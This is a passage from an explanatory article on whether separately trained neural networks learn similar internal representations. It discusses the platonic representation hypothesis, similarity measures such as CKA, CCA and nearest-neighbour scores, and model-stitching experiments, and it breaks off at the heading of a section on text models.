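# Do independently trained neural networks learn the same representations, and does that show that the training objective fixes their internal structure?

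## What would it mean for an objective to fix a network's internal structure?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Two networks trained separately end up with different numbers inside them, but they often group their inputs internally in much the same way. To some degree, this holds even for networks that differ in design, in training data, and in whether they process pictures or text. Some researchers take the similarity as a sign that training was more or less bound to produce this result. If they are right, the training objective might explain what is inside a network, and researchers could find out without examining the network itself.

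A network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. The neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and in a common design replaces a negative total with zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) of ways to compare networks, defines the representation at a layer as a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Each row is the vector of the layer's activations for one input.

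The weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them to make one quantity, the loss or objective, as small as possible on the training data. An algorithm called the optimiser works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves it a little, and repeats this many times. The whole process, from random weights to finished network, is called a training run.

### A small example

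Suppose a network receives two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has one layer of two neurons between its input and output. The loss is the average squared error over the four possible images.

In both network A and network B, these two neurons replace negative totals with zero. In network A, one neuron computes the left pixel minus the right pixel, the other computes the right minus the left, and the output is their sum. In network B, the first neuron adds the two pixels, the second adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

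| Image (left, right) | Activations in A | Activations in B | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Both networks have zero loss, but their representations differ in which images they place close together. Network A gives the all-black and all-white images identical activations and keeps the two mixed images apart. Network B gives the mixed images identical activations and keeps the all-black and all-white images far apart. No image has the same nearest neighbour in A as in B. A training run that reaches either set of weights stays there because the loss cannot fall further, so which network results depends on the starting point and the path training takes. How often large networks differ in this way is an empirical question that this toy example cannot answer.

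At least five things shape the result of a training run:

- the objective, which is squared error in the example and, for most language models, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text;
- the data, here four labelled images (the same squared error with other labels would produce a network that does something else, so objective and data need separate names);
- the architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of layers and neurons;
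- the optimiser, including settings such as the size of its steps;
- the seed, the random number that sets the initial weights and the order in which the data arrive.

Architecture and optimiser can favour some solutions over others that have the same loss. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

Authors give different lists of the factors that shape a trained network. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, count the data distribution, the number of training examples, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure, and treat the randomness of a run separately. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, a paper about networks as models of the brain, name only an architecture, an objective function and a learning rule. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes this shorter list as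 attractive because it is compact and one can regard a network's computations as emerging from it. The same review concedes that the dataset is not compact, so an explanation that includes a million photographs as well as a one-line loss is no longer short.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from similar networks to explanation by objective joins claims that different authors make separately. Written out, it goes as follows.

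1. Separately trained networks come to have similar representations.
2. These networks share little besides the objective and the world that their data describe.
3. So the objective and the data determine the internal structure.
4. So one can explain that structure from the objective, without examining the mechanism.

Step 1 is to measure how similar two networks' representations are. This involves feeding both networks the same inputs, comparing their activations, and checking the score against what unrelated representations would get by chance. We also have to specify what kind of similarity the score captures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says the notion of convergence "remains underspecified" on this point.

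Measurement is not enough for step 2, because the networks may also share other things, such as a general architecture. Many of the language models that researchers compare are transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, controlled for this by also comparing models that still had their random initial weights. The untrained models scored 0.864 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while the trained models scored 0.612. The paper concludes that training pushes representations apart and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. The two scores don't establish this, since training might destroy one kind of similarity while building another. But they do show that a high score among networks of one architecture is not by itself evidence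 about the objective.

The word "determine" in step 3 also covers runs that nobody has carried out. Finding a hundred similar networks does not rule out a dissimilar one with an equally low loss. Researchers could get better evidence by changing one of the five factors while holding the others fixed, or by proving that all optimal solutions of a learning problem are the same up to some stated class of transformations, a property called identifiability.

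Shi and colleagues offer a way to make the claim exact. Given a criterion Q for when two representations count as the same, p<sub>Q</sub> is the probability that two independently trained networks meet it. Agreement is reliable at level 1 − δ if p<sub>Q</sub> is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. In these terms, an objective and a body of data fix a network's structure, as far as Q measures it, if p<sub>Q</sub> stays close to one whatever the architecture, optimiser and seed. Shi and colleagues do not expect this for every Q. They hypothesise that training procedure, objective, sample size and model class each determine agreement on different criteria.

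Step 4 is partly philosophical. Its appeal is clear from an observation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained weights are far harder to understand. Cao and Yamins say when the step would work. They picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is performance on the task. If there is one peak, or if all good solutions resemble each other, then a system that does the task had to have the features it has, and the task explains them. If there are many peaks far apart, the solution a system reaches is mostly an accident of its history. They expect harder tasks to leave fewer and more similar solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They present explanation by task as a complement to explanation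 by mechanism.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because step 3 concerns the joint effect of the objective and the data, whereas step 4 mentions only the objective. Even the objective and the data together may not determine what we most want to know, such as how a network responds to a new input. Given two mid-grey pixels, each with the value 0.5, network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 1. Someone who knew only the loss and the four training images could not have predicted either output.

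### Grades of sameness

All four steps depend on how much two networks must have in common to count as having the same structure. The usual candidates run from strict to loose:

| Grade | What may differ | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | Nothing | Every activation, neuron by neuron |
| Same up to reordering | The order of neurons in a layer | Each neuron has an exact counterpart |
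| Same up to rotation | How the information spreads over individual neurons | All distances and angles between inputs |
| Same up to any linear map | Distances and angles as well | Whatever a linear readout can extract |
| Same neighbours | The distances, as long as the closest inputs stay closest | Each input's set of nearest inputs |
| Same outputs | Everything inside | The answers on the tested inputs |

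Hardly anyone asks for the strictest grade of sameness, which would require matching neurons to have the same positions in their layers. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling a layer's neurons, and their outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. A neuron's position in its layer therefore carries no meaning.

It is more contentious to treat two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map relates them. The argument for doing so is that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo the map, so the whole network would behave as before. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives two reasons against it. First, a measure that ignores such maps cannot tell representations apart if the layer has at least as many neurons as the test has inputs. With four inputs and four neurons, for example,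 some invertible linear map carries any four independent vectors onto any other four independent vectors. Second, training is sensitive to these maps, so two layers that differ by one may hold the same information and still learn differently from then on.

Among the four strictest grades, sameness under one implies sameness under the next. This pattern stops at nearest neighbours, because a linear map can stretch one direction so strongly that every input gets new neighbours. Two networks can also agree on all neighbours even though no linear map connects them. Shi and colleagues therefore arrange criteria in a lattice, an ordering with branches. Nearest neighbours are on one branch, and the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, is on another. Two networks can match on one and differ on the other.

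Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But two networks can give the same outputs without having the same representations. Networks A and B have the same outputs on all four images, yet no map of any kind turns the activations of one into those of the other.

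### From convergent learning to the platonic hypothesis

The question in its modern form goes back to Li and colleagues, who called the possibility that separately trained networks learn the same features "convergent learning". They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights. All four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly, and the experimenters wanted to know whether networks that performed equally well had also learned the same features. Many neurons had a near-perfect counterpart in another network and some had none, while groups of neurons covered the same small subspaces with different individual neurons. The idea became a working assumption of a research programme when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study networks by tracing features (properties of the input that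 a network encodes) and circuits (the weighted connections between features). One of their three founding claims was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was chiefly that detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns appeared in several vision networks. They thought that if universality held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, and that if it failed, researchers would have to study important models one at a time.

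Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internals, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks have roughly the same ones. If the second is right, one should be able to plug the early layers of one good network into another without much loss of performance, and early layers from a better network should improve a weaker one. Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions by joining the parts through a simple trainable layer. The choice of that layer determines how closely the networks' representations must match to pass the test, since a layer that can only reorder neurons can correct fewer differences than one that can apply any linear map.

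*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) turns the Anna Karenina scenario into a claim about a trend. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". It also proposes that this shared model reflects the joint distribution of the events in the world that generate the data. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same events, and a network that models either of them well enough ends up modelling the events. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

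Representations are "converging" if they agree more as models become larger and more capable, even if agreement is still low. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by the share of nearest neighbours they have in common. This score rose with language ability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks, and accept that two models cannot fully agree if their inputs carry different information.

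The hypothesis is an imperfect fit for the four-step argument. If networks with different objectives converge, no particular objective can be what fixes the part they share. The cause must be the world behind the data, something the objectives have in common, or the networks' design. Huh and colleagues appeal to all of these. They suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once and that different objectives may have similar optimal solutions, but they also cite deep networks' inductive bias towards simple solutions, which is not a product of the loss alone. They allow that researchers' preference for human-like systems, and hardware that suits some designs better than others, may also have contributed to the trend.

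Papers published in 2026 disagree about what the convergence claim means. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) narrows it to local neighbourhoods, whereas *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that convergence extends to global structure but weakens as the test demands closer agreement on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. A philosophical paper, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), suggests more modestly that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, with no commitment to a single underlying reality. Shi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the grades of sameness. They argue that the hypothesis, taken literally,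 requires networks to agree on all distances between inputs, while the main evidence for it compares only sets of nearest neighbours.

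## How is the similarity of two networks' representations measured?

A similarity measure reduces two networks' activations on the same inputs to one number. Each network's activations form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not, because one layer may have 500 neurons and the other 2,000, and a neuron's position is arbitrary even when the widths match. Most measures avoid this problem by comparing how inputs relate to each other within each network, or by searching for a map between the two sets of activations. Model stitching instead runs one network's activations through the other network's later layers.

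### Kernels, CKA and RSA

Let x<sub>i</sub> be the activation vector that a network assigns to input i. The network's kernel is the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs:

K<sub>ij</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

A kernel contains the inner product of a layer's activation vectors for each pair of inputs. An inner product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. With n inputs, the kernel has n rows and n columns however many neurons the layer has, so kernels for the same inputs have the same shape. This lets Huh and colleagues compare a vision model with a language model by computing the vision model's kernel from a set of photographs and the language model's kernel from their captions.

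Centred kernel alignment (CKA) begins by subtracting from each neuron its average activation. If K and L are the two networks' kernels after this step, then

CKA = Σ K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ K<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ L<sub>ij</sub>²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two kernels. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if one centred kernel is a multiple of the other. Rotating the activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves it unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which proposed CKA for comparing networks, defends this choice by pointing to training: if the initial weights favour no direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of paths that training can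 take.

CKA can be very low for networks that do the same thing. It is 0.04 for the two small networks that detect whether two pixels differ.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances instead of inner products. If d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between inputs i and j in one network and d′<sub>ij</sub> the distance in the other, then

RSA = correlation of d<sub>ij</sub> with d′<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs

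Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation also leaves RSA unchanged. A perfect RSA score is a slightly weaker condition than a perfect CKA score, because two lists correlate perfectly whenever one is an increasing linear function of the other.

### The CCA family and nearest neighbours

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the width of the narrower layer. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations:

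R²<sub>CCA</sub> = (ρ<sub>1</sub>² + … + ρ<sub>p</sub>²) / p

Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations does not change this score. Two variants reduce the influence of directions in which the activations hardly vary. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops those directions at the start, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives them less weight in the average.

CKA and CCA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. The principal components of a representation are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the variance along component i of the first network, and let u<sub>i</sub> be the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length one. With μ<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> for the second network, the scores become

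R²<sub>CCA</sub> = Σ (u<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>)² / p

CKA = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>(u<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>)² / √(Σ λ<sub>i</sub>² × Σ μ<sub>j</sub>²)

CCA counts every component equally, no matter how little variance it has. CKA weights the agreement between each pair of components by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance components can determine the score.

This weighting means that CKA can fall below 1 for networks that encode the same features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can each lower CKA in this way. For example, if two networks encode the same two unrelated features and differ only in that the second has nine copies of the neuron for the first feature, their CKA is 0.78, while their CCA is still 1.

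The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) discards the size of all distances. If N<sub>k</sub>(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in one network and N′<sub>k</sub>(i) the set in the other, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N<sub>k</sub>(i) ∩ N′<sub>k</sub>(i)| / k

The vertical bars denote the number of inputs that the two sets share. Any distortion that leaves each input with the same k nearest inputs leaves the score unchanged.

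| Measure | What it compares | What leaves it unchanged | Grade of sameness it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Centred inner products | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Same up to rotation, ignoring overall size |
| RSA | Distances | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Roughly the same grade as CKA |
| CCA | Best-correlated sums of neurons | Any invertible linear map | Same up to any linear map |
| mKNN | Sets of nearest inputs | Anything that preserves those sets | Same neighbours |

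### A worked example

Suppose three networks each have a single neuron in the layer of interest and receive six pictures. Call their representations X, Y and Z.

| Picture | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Horse | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Car | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Bus | −10 | −12 | −10 |
| Train | −12 | −10 | −120 |

Y is X with the dog and the horse swapped, and the bus and the train swapped. Z is the same as X except that the train is ten times as far out.

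With one neuron, each entry of the kernel is the product of two activations, and CKA simplifies to (Σ x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>)² / (Σ x<sub>i</sub>² × Σ y<sub>i</sub>²). The activations in X and in Y already average zero, so they need no centering. The products x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> add up to 642, and the squared activations add up to 650 in each representation, so CKA is 642²/650², or 0.98.

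Comparing only each picture's nearest neighbour gives the opposite result. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in X and the horse in Y, and the nearest neighbours of the other five pictures also change, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. Randomly chosen neighbours would average 0.2. With k = 2, mKNN is 1, because every picture's two nearest neighbours are the other members of its group in both representations.

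| Score | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Shared links of the minimum spanning tree | 0.6 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| RSA | 0.98 | 0.26 |

For X and Z, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. All nearest neighbours match, but one extreme point reduces CKA by more than half. A later layer that output "animal" for positive numbers and "vehicle" for negative ones would produce the same six labels from X, Y or Z. An extreme point can also raise CKA. If both networks place the same picture far enough from the rest, CKA approaches 1 however they arrange the other pictures.

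These disagreements could reflect a difference in scale, since mKNN compares each input's immediate surroundings and CKA compares the whole set. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points to a second difference, which is that mKNN depends on which inputs are close and CKA on how close they are. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole set but ignores the size of distances, the share of links that the two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. X and Z agree perfectly on this measure. The paper also makes mKNN stricter by giving each shared neighbour a weight of exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ), where d and d′ are its distances in the two networks after rescaling. The weight is 1 if the distances match and shrinks as they diverge, faster for small τ.

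### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, follow a common version of the procedure:

1. Take the layers of network A up to some depth (the sender) and the layers of network B after that depth (the receiver), and freeze the weights of both.
2. Place a small new layer with random weights between them. For image networks it applies one linear map at every position in the image, together with a standard rescaling of the activations.
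3. Train only this layer on a task.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with the accuracy of B on its own. If it is at least as high, A and B count as compatible at that depth.

Geometric measures count all the variation in a layer, including variation that no later layer uses, while the stitched network's accuracy depends only on what the receiver can turn into correct answers. Unlike CKA or mKNN, stitching can also give different results in each direction, because B may be able to use A's representation when A cannot use B's. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by deriving a bound on a stitched model's error from the alignment of the two kernels.

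Two networks can stitch together well without encoding the same information. Smith and colleagues trained a receiver to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape helped it. They trained one sender to classify plain patches of colour. They then trained the stitching layer on images in which each digit had its own background colour. The combined network did better than the receiver alone, even though the sender had learned colour rather than shape.

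Information about shape could still have passed through a sender that had never learned to use it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone and used a receiver that had learned only greyscale digits. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every depth. They then replaced the sender's output with points scattered around a random vector for each class, and fed these through a stitching layer into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From the third of six depths onwards, accuracy was between 96.6% and 100%, compared with the network's 76.1% on ImageNet photographs.

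Smith and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the representations were well clustered. If a sender groups its inputs into tight clusters, one per class, the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to some class, regardless of what put the inputs into that cluster. Accuracy fell when the researchers increased the scatter around the random vectors.

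Stitching does not always succeed, which somewhat limits the objection. At the two earliest depths of the ImageNet network, random clusters gave accuracies below 5%. A ten-class ImageNet network stitched into a birdsong classifier succeeded only when the stitch was just before the final layer, where accuracy was 88.4% against a baseline of 78.0%. But a failed stitch is hard to interpret, because a suitable map may exist that training did not find. The experiments with colour patches and random clusters also depart from normal practice, because the stitching layer learns a task that the receiver never learned. The first colour experiment does not have this problem.

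Part of the problem is what the stitching layer is trained to do. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares several options. Training the layer to produce correct labels, or to reproduce the receiver's usual outputs, can overstate similarity, because the layer may exploit irregularities in how the receiver decides. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activations at the joint can understate similarity, because it penalises differences that the later layers would ignore. The paper proposes training the layer to match the receiver's activations from the joint up to the second-to-last layer. In reply to Smith and colleagues, it argues that standard stitching fails because it ignores each network's invariances, meaning the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same.

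### Testing the measures

No one knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers have to test similarity measures on cases where they assume the answer is clear. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* assumed that if two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart. In ten image networks of ten layers each, CKA identified the right counterpart 99.3% of the time. Linear regression did so 45.4% of the time, and measures in the CCA family between 1.4% and 15.1%. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers.

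Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, added the opposite requirement that a measure should also detect when a representation loses something important. They took BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the weakest. A simple classifier trained on the intact layer could tell positive from negative film reviews with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For each measure, they recorded the point at which the damaged layer became less similar to the original than the same layer of a network trained from another random seed.

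CKA reached this point only after 97% of the components had been deleted and the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 63%. PWCCA reached it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA failed the seed test, because it rated the seventh layers of two BERT networks as less similar to each other than either was to any other layer of its own network. Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method, fell between the two. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the remaining squared distances.

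Ding and colleagues also questioned the idea that a good measure should be unaffected by the seed. They examined 100 BERT networks with the same starting weights but different seeds in a final stage of training. The networks did about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on a set designed to expose reliance on a bad rule of thumb. The rank correlation between differences in similarity and differences in accuracy on that set was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So some of what looks like noise between seeds reflects differences in behaviour. On two harder sets, where the seed of the main training stage also varied, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

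*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison. It ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for images, text and graphs (data about nodes and their links). Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The others check whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, networks that rely on different cues, networks trained on more or less distorted data, and layers at different depths. No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It is closely related to mKNN, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

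In the test most relevant to shared structure, Klabunde and colleagues added a cue to the training data that revealed the label reliably for some networks and unreliably for others. In their example with an image network, CKA and Jaccard similarity both scored 1.00, separating the groups perfectly. For BERT on film reviews, they scored only 0.38 and 0.64. The benchmark covers only final hidden layers, and some of its assumed answers would be wrong if networks that behave alike differ internally.

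The choice of test inputs also affects the result, especially for local measures, which emphasise small distances. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeated its measurements on 500 random subsets of images. Ordinary CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, while a local version still varied slightly more with 30,000. CKA is also biased towards 1 when the neurons far outnumber the inputs.

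### Easy features and variance

CKA, RSA and Procrustes all give most weight to whatever varies most, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that variance often doesn't reflect importance. They draw on experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small network was trained to output two properties of its input. The easy property could be read from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network output both without error on new inputs, and its last step was the same kind of calculation for each. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. If each property lay along one principal component in two such networks, CKA would give agreement on the easy property a hundred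 times the weight of agreement on the hard one.

RSA produced misleading rankings in these experiments. Networks that had learned both properties looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same several hard properties scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

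Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons for the imbalance. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap. The other is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and no linear map turns one into another. Whether two pixels differ is such a feature, which is why the two pixel networks could both be right and still score 0.04.

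A high score between networks with different objectives may therefore come mainly from simple features that networks learn under almost any objective. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why very different architectures match brain recordings about equally well. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the parts that don't match may contain the same difficult computation in two incompatible forms.

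## Do networks trained on the same kind of data represent it alike?

Image networks learn representations that have much in common with those of other image networks, and the same is true among language models. Researchers have found this for networks that differ in seed, training set and even objective. They have less evidence that representations become more similar as networks grow, and much of it comes from image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

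### Stitching image networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced model stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with those of three other networks in turn: one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on both. They trained a linear stitching layer between the two parts on ImageNet photographs, then measured how often the combined network's top answer was wrong. AlexNet on its own is wrong 43% of the time.

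| Layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The error was over 99% without a stitching layer, so the networks did not match neuron by neuron. Adding one made the first two layers nearly interchangeable, whichever photographs the sender was trained on. The fifth layer was more specific to its training data, but even with a sender trained on Places, the stitched network classified 35% of images correctly across ImageNet's thousand categories.

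Bansal and colleagues varied more conditions. They first trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same architecture but different seeds within each pair. They did this for six architectures, including a transformer, and stitched each pair together at several depths. Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the two networks shared no training images.

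Another experiment varied the training objective. One ImageNet network learned to name the object in each photograph. Others learned from the photographs without labels, using SimCLR, SwAV or DINO, and only their final linear classifier used labels. Layers from these networks fitted into the first network at every depth, lowering accuracy by at most 5 points. In a smaller version of the experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 3 points, even though CKA between the same two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

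Even a network trained on labels that only distinguished animals from objects could supply the first half of a ten-class network without hurting its performance. Networks trained with 10% or 50% of their labels randomised could do the same, but a network trained on entirely random labels could not.

The networks still matched despite these changes in objective and labels, so the photographs and architecture they shared must explain much of the match. Bansal and colleagues also credit the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent. A network with more weights than it needs has a vast number of weight settings with minimal loss, and they conjecture that stochastic gradient descent almost always reaches settings compatible with each other.

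The stitching layer itself might also account for the stitched network's performance. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. This control does not rule out Smith and colleagues' explanation, because untrained networks don't cluster their inputs by class as trained classifiers do. Successful stitches at early layers, where random clusters failed, are therefore better evidence than those near the output.

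In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella and colleagues (2022) connected text models without fitting a stitching layer. According to Huh and colleagues, the method instead uses the kernel, which rotation leaves unchanged, to connect the models. An encoder (the part of a network that turns text into a vector) trained on English could then work with a decoder (the part that turns the vector into an output) trained on French.

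### Wider and more accurate networks

Showing convergence requires comparing networks of different sizes, not just finding that networks of one size are compatible. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10. Networks within a group had the same width but different initial weights, and width varied between groups. They defined the distance between two networks as one minus their PWCCA score. Networks in the wider groups were much closer to each other than networks in the narrower groups, and more accurate on new photographs. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96, but because both changed with width, it cannot show whether size or accuracy was responsible for the smaller distances.

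*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* showed the same effect of width using CKA. Early layers stopped benefiting from extra width sooner than later ones. Early layers, but not later ones, were also similar across networks trained on different datasets, which agrees with Lenc and Vedaldi's results for Places.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a better network has a better version of the same representation. They trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and inserted early layers from each into the network trained on 10,000. The layers trained on 25,000 images improved it. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but the reverse substitution did not help. So the smaller networks could use the larger networks' representations. But this experiment doesn't test whether two large networks have more similar representations than two small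 ones.

Morcos and colleagues also found two limits to the agreement. For the first, they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. All five received the same random labels. These networks reached almost zero loss, as did five networks trained on the true labels. In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar to one another. In later layers, the memorising networks were much less similar to one another than the true-label networks were, and they differed from one another as much as they differed from the true-label networks.

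The memorising networks had the same architecture, objective, photographs and labels, and all of them met the objective almost perfectly, but their later layers differed widely. The later layers of networks trained on true labels were more alike, which suggests that networks learn similar representations when the data contain a regularity they can learn. Even these layers were well short of a perfect match.

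The second limit concerns the optimiser. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different initial weights and learning rates (the size of the optimiser's steps). When they compared the eighth layer of every pair, the networks fell into five clusters. An earlier test of how well the networks performed after neurons were removed had produced almost the same five groups, so the similarity measure did not create the clusters. If the objective and the data had fixed that layer's structure, the networks should have formed one cluster.

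### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues carried out a broader comparison, using 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data:

- 17 vision transformers of very different sizes, which had learned to classify photographs, to fill in hidden parts of them, to match them to captions, or to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same photograph;
- 11 networks of a type called ResNet-50, trained by contrastive learning (which places related images close together and unrelated ones apart) on ImageNet, Places or one of nine sets of synthetic images;
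- 49 smaller ResNet-18 networks, trained with a similar objective on part of ImageNet, Places or one of 47 other sets of realistic and synthetic images;
- one ResNet-50 with random weights.

They measured each model's capability on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representation and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then sorted the models into bins by their performance on these tasks.

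Huh and colleagues also fed every model 1,000 photographs from Places and computed mKNN with k = 10 for pairs of models in the same bin. Two models with unrelated neighbours would score about 0.01 on average, because each photograph's ten nearest neighbours are drawn from 999 others. The average score rose with the number of tasks that the models in a bin could solve. When they plotted the models as points, with high-scoring pairs close together, the strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

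This result suggests that more competent models have more similar representations, but it doesn't cleanly test whether larger models do, because size, architecture and training data all vary together in this collection. Many of the ResNets were trained only on synthetic images, each on a different set, and then compared on photographs. Their representations may have differed because of their training data rather than their size or competence. The strongest models probably include many of the large transformers, which were trained on real photographs and share a general design. Separating these explanations would require varying size within a single architecture and dataset, as Morcos and colleagues did.

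The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. They switched to nearest neighbours because they considered CKA too strict. They did not think it critical that networks agree on the distance between, say, an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable if the hypothesis is about which things count as similar, but it limits their result to the "same neighbours" grade.

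### Translating between text models without paired examples

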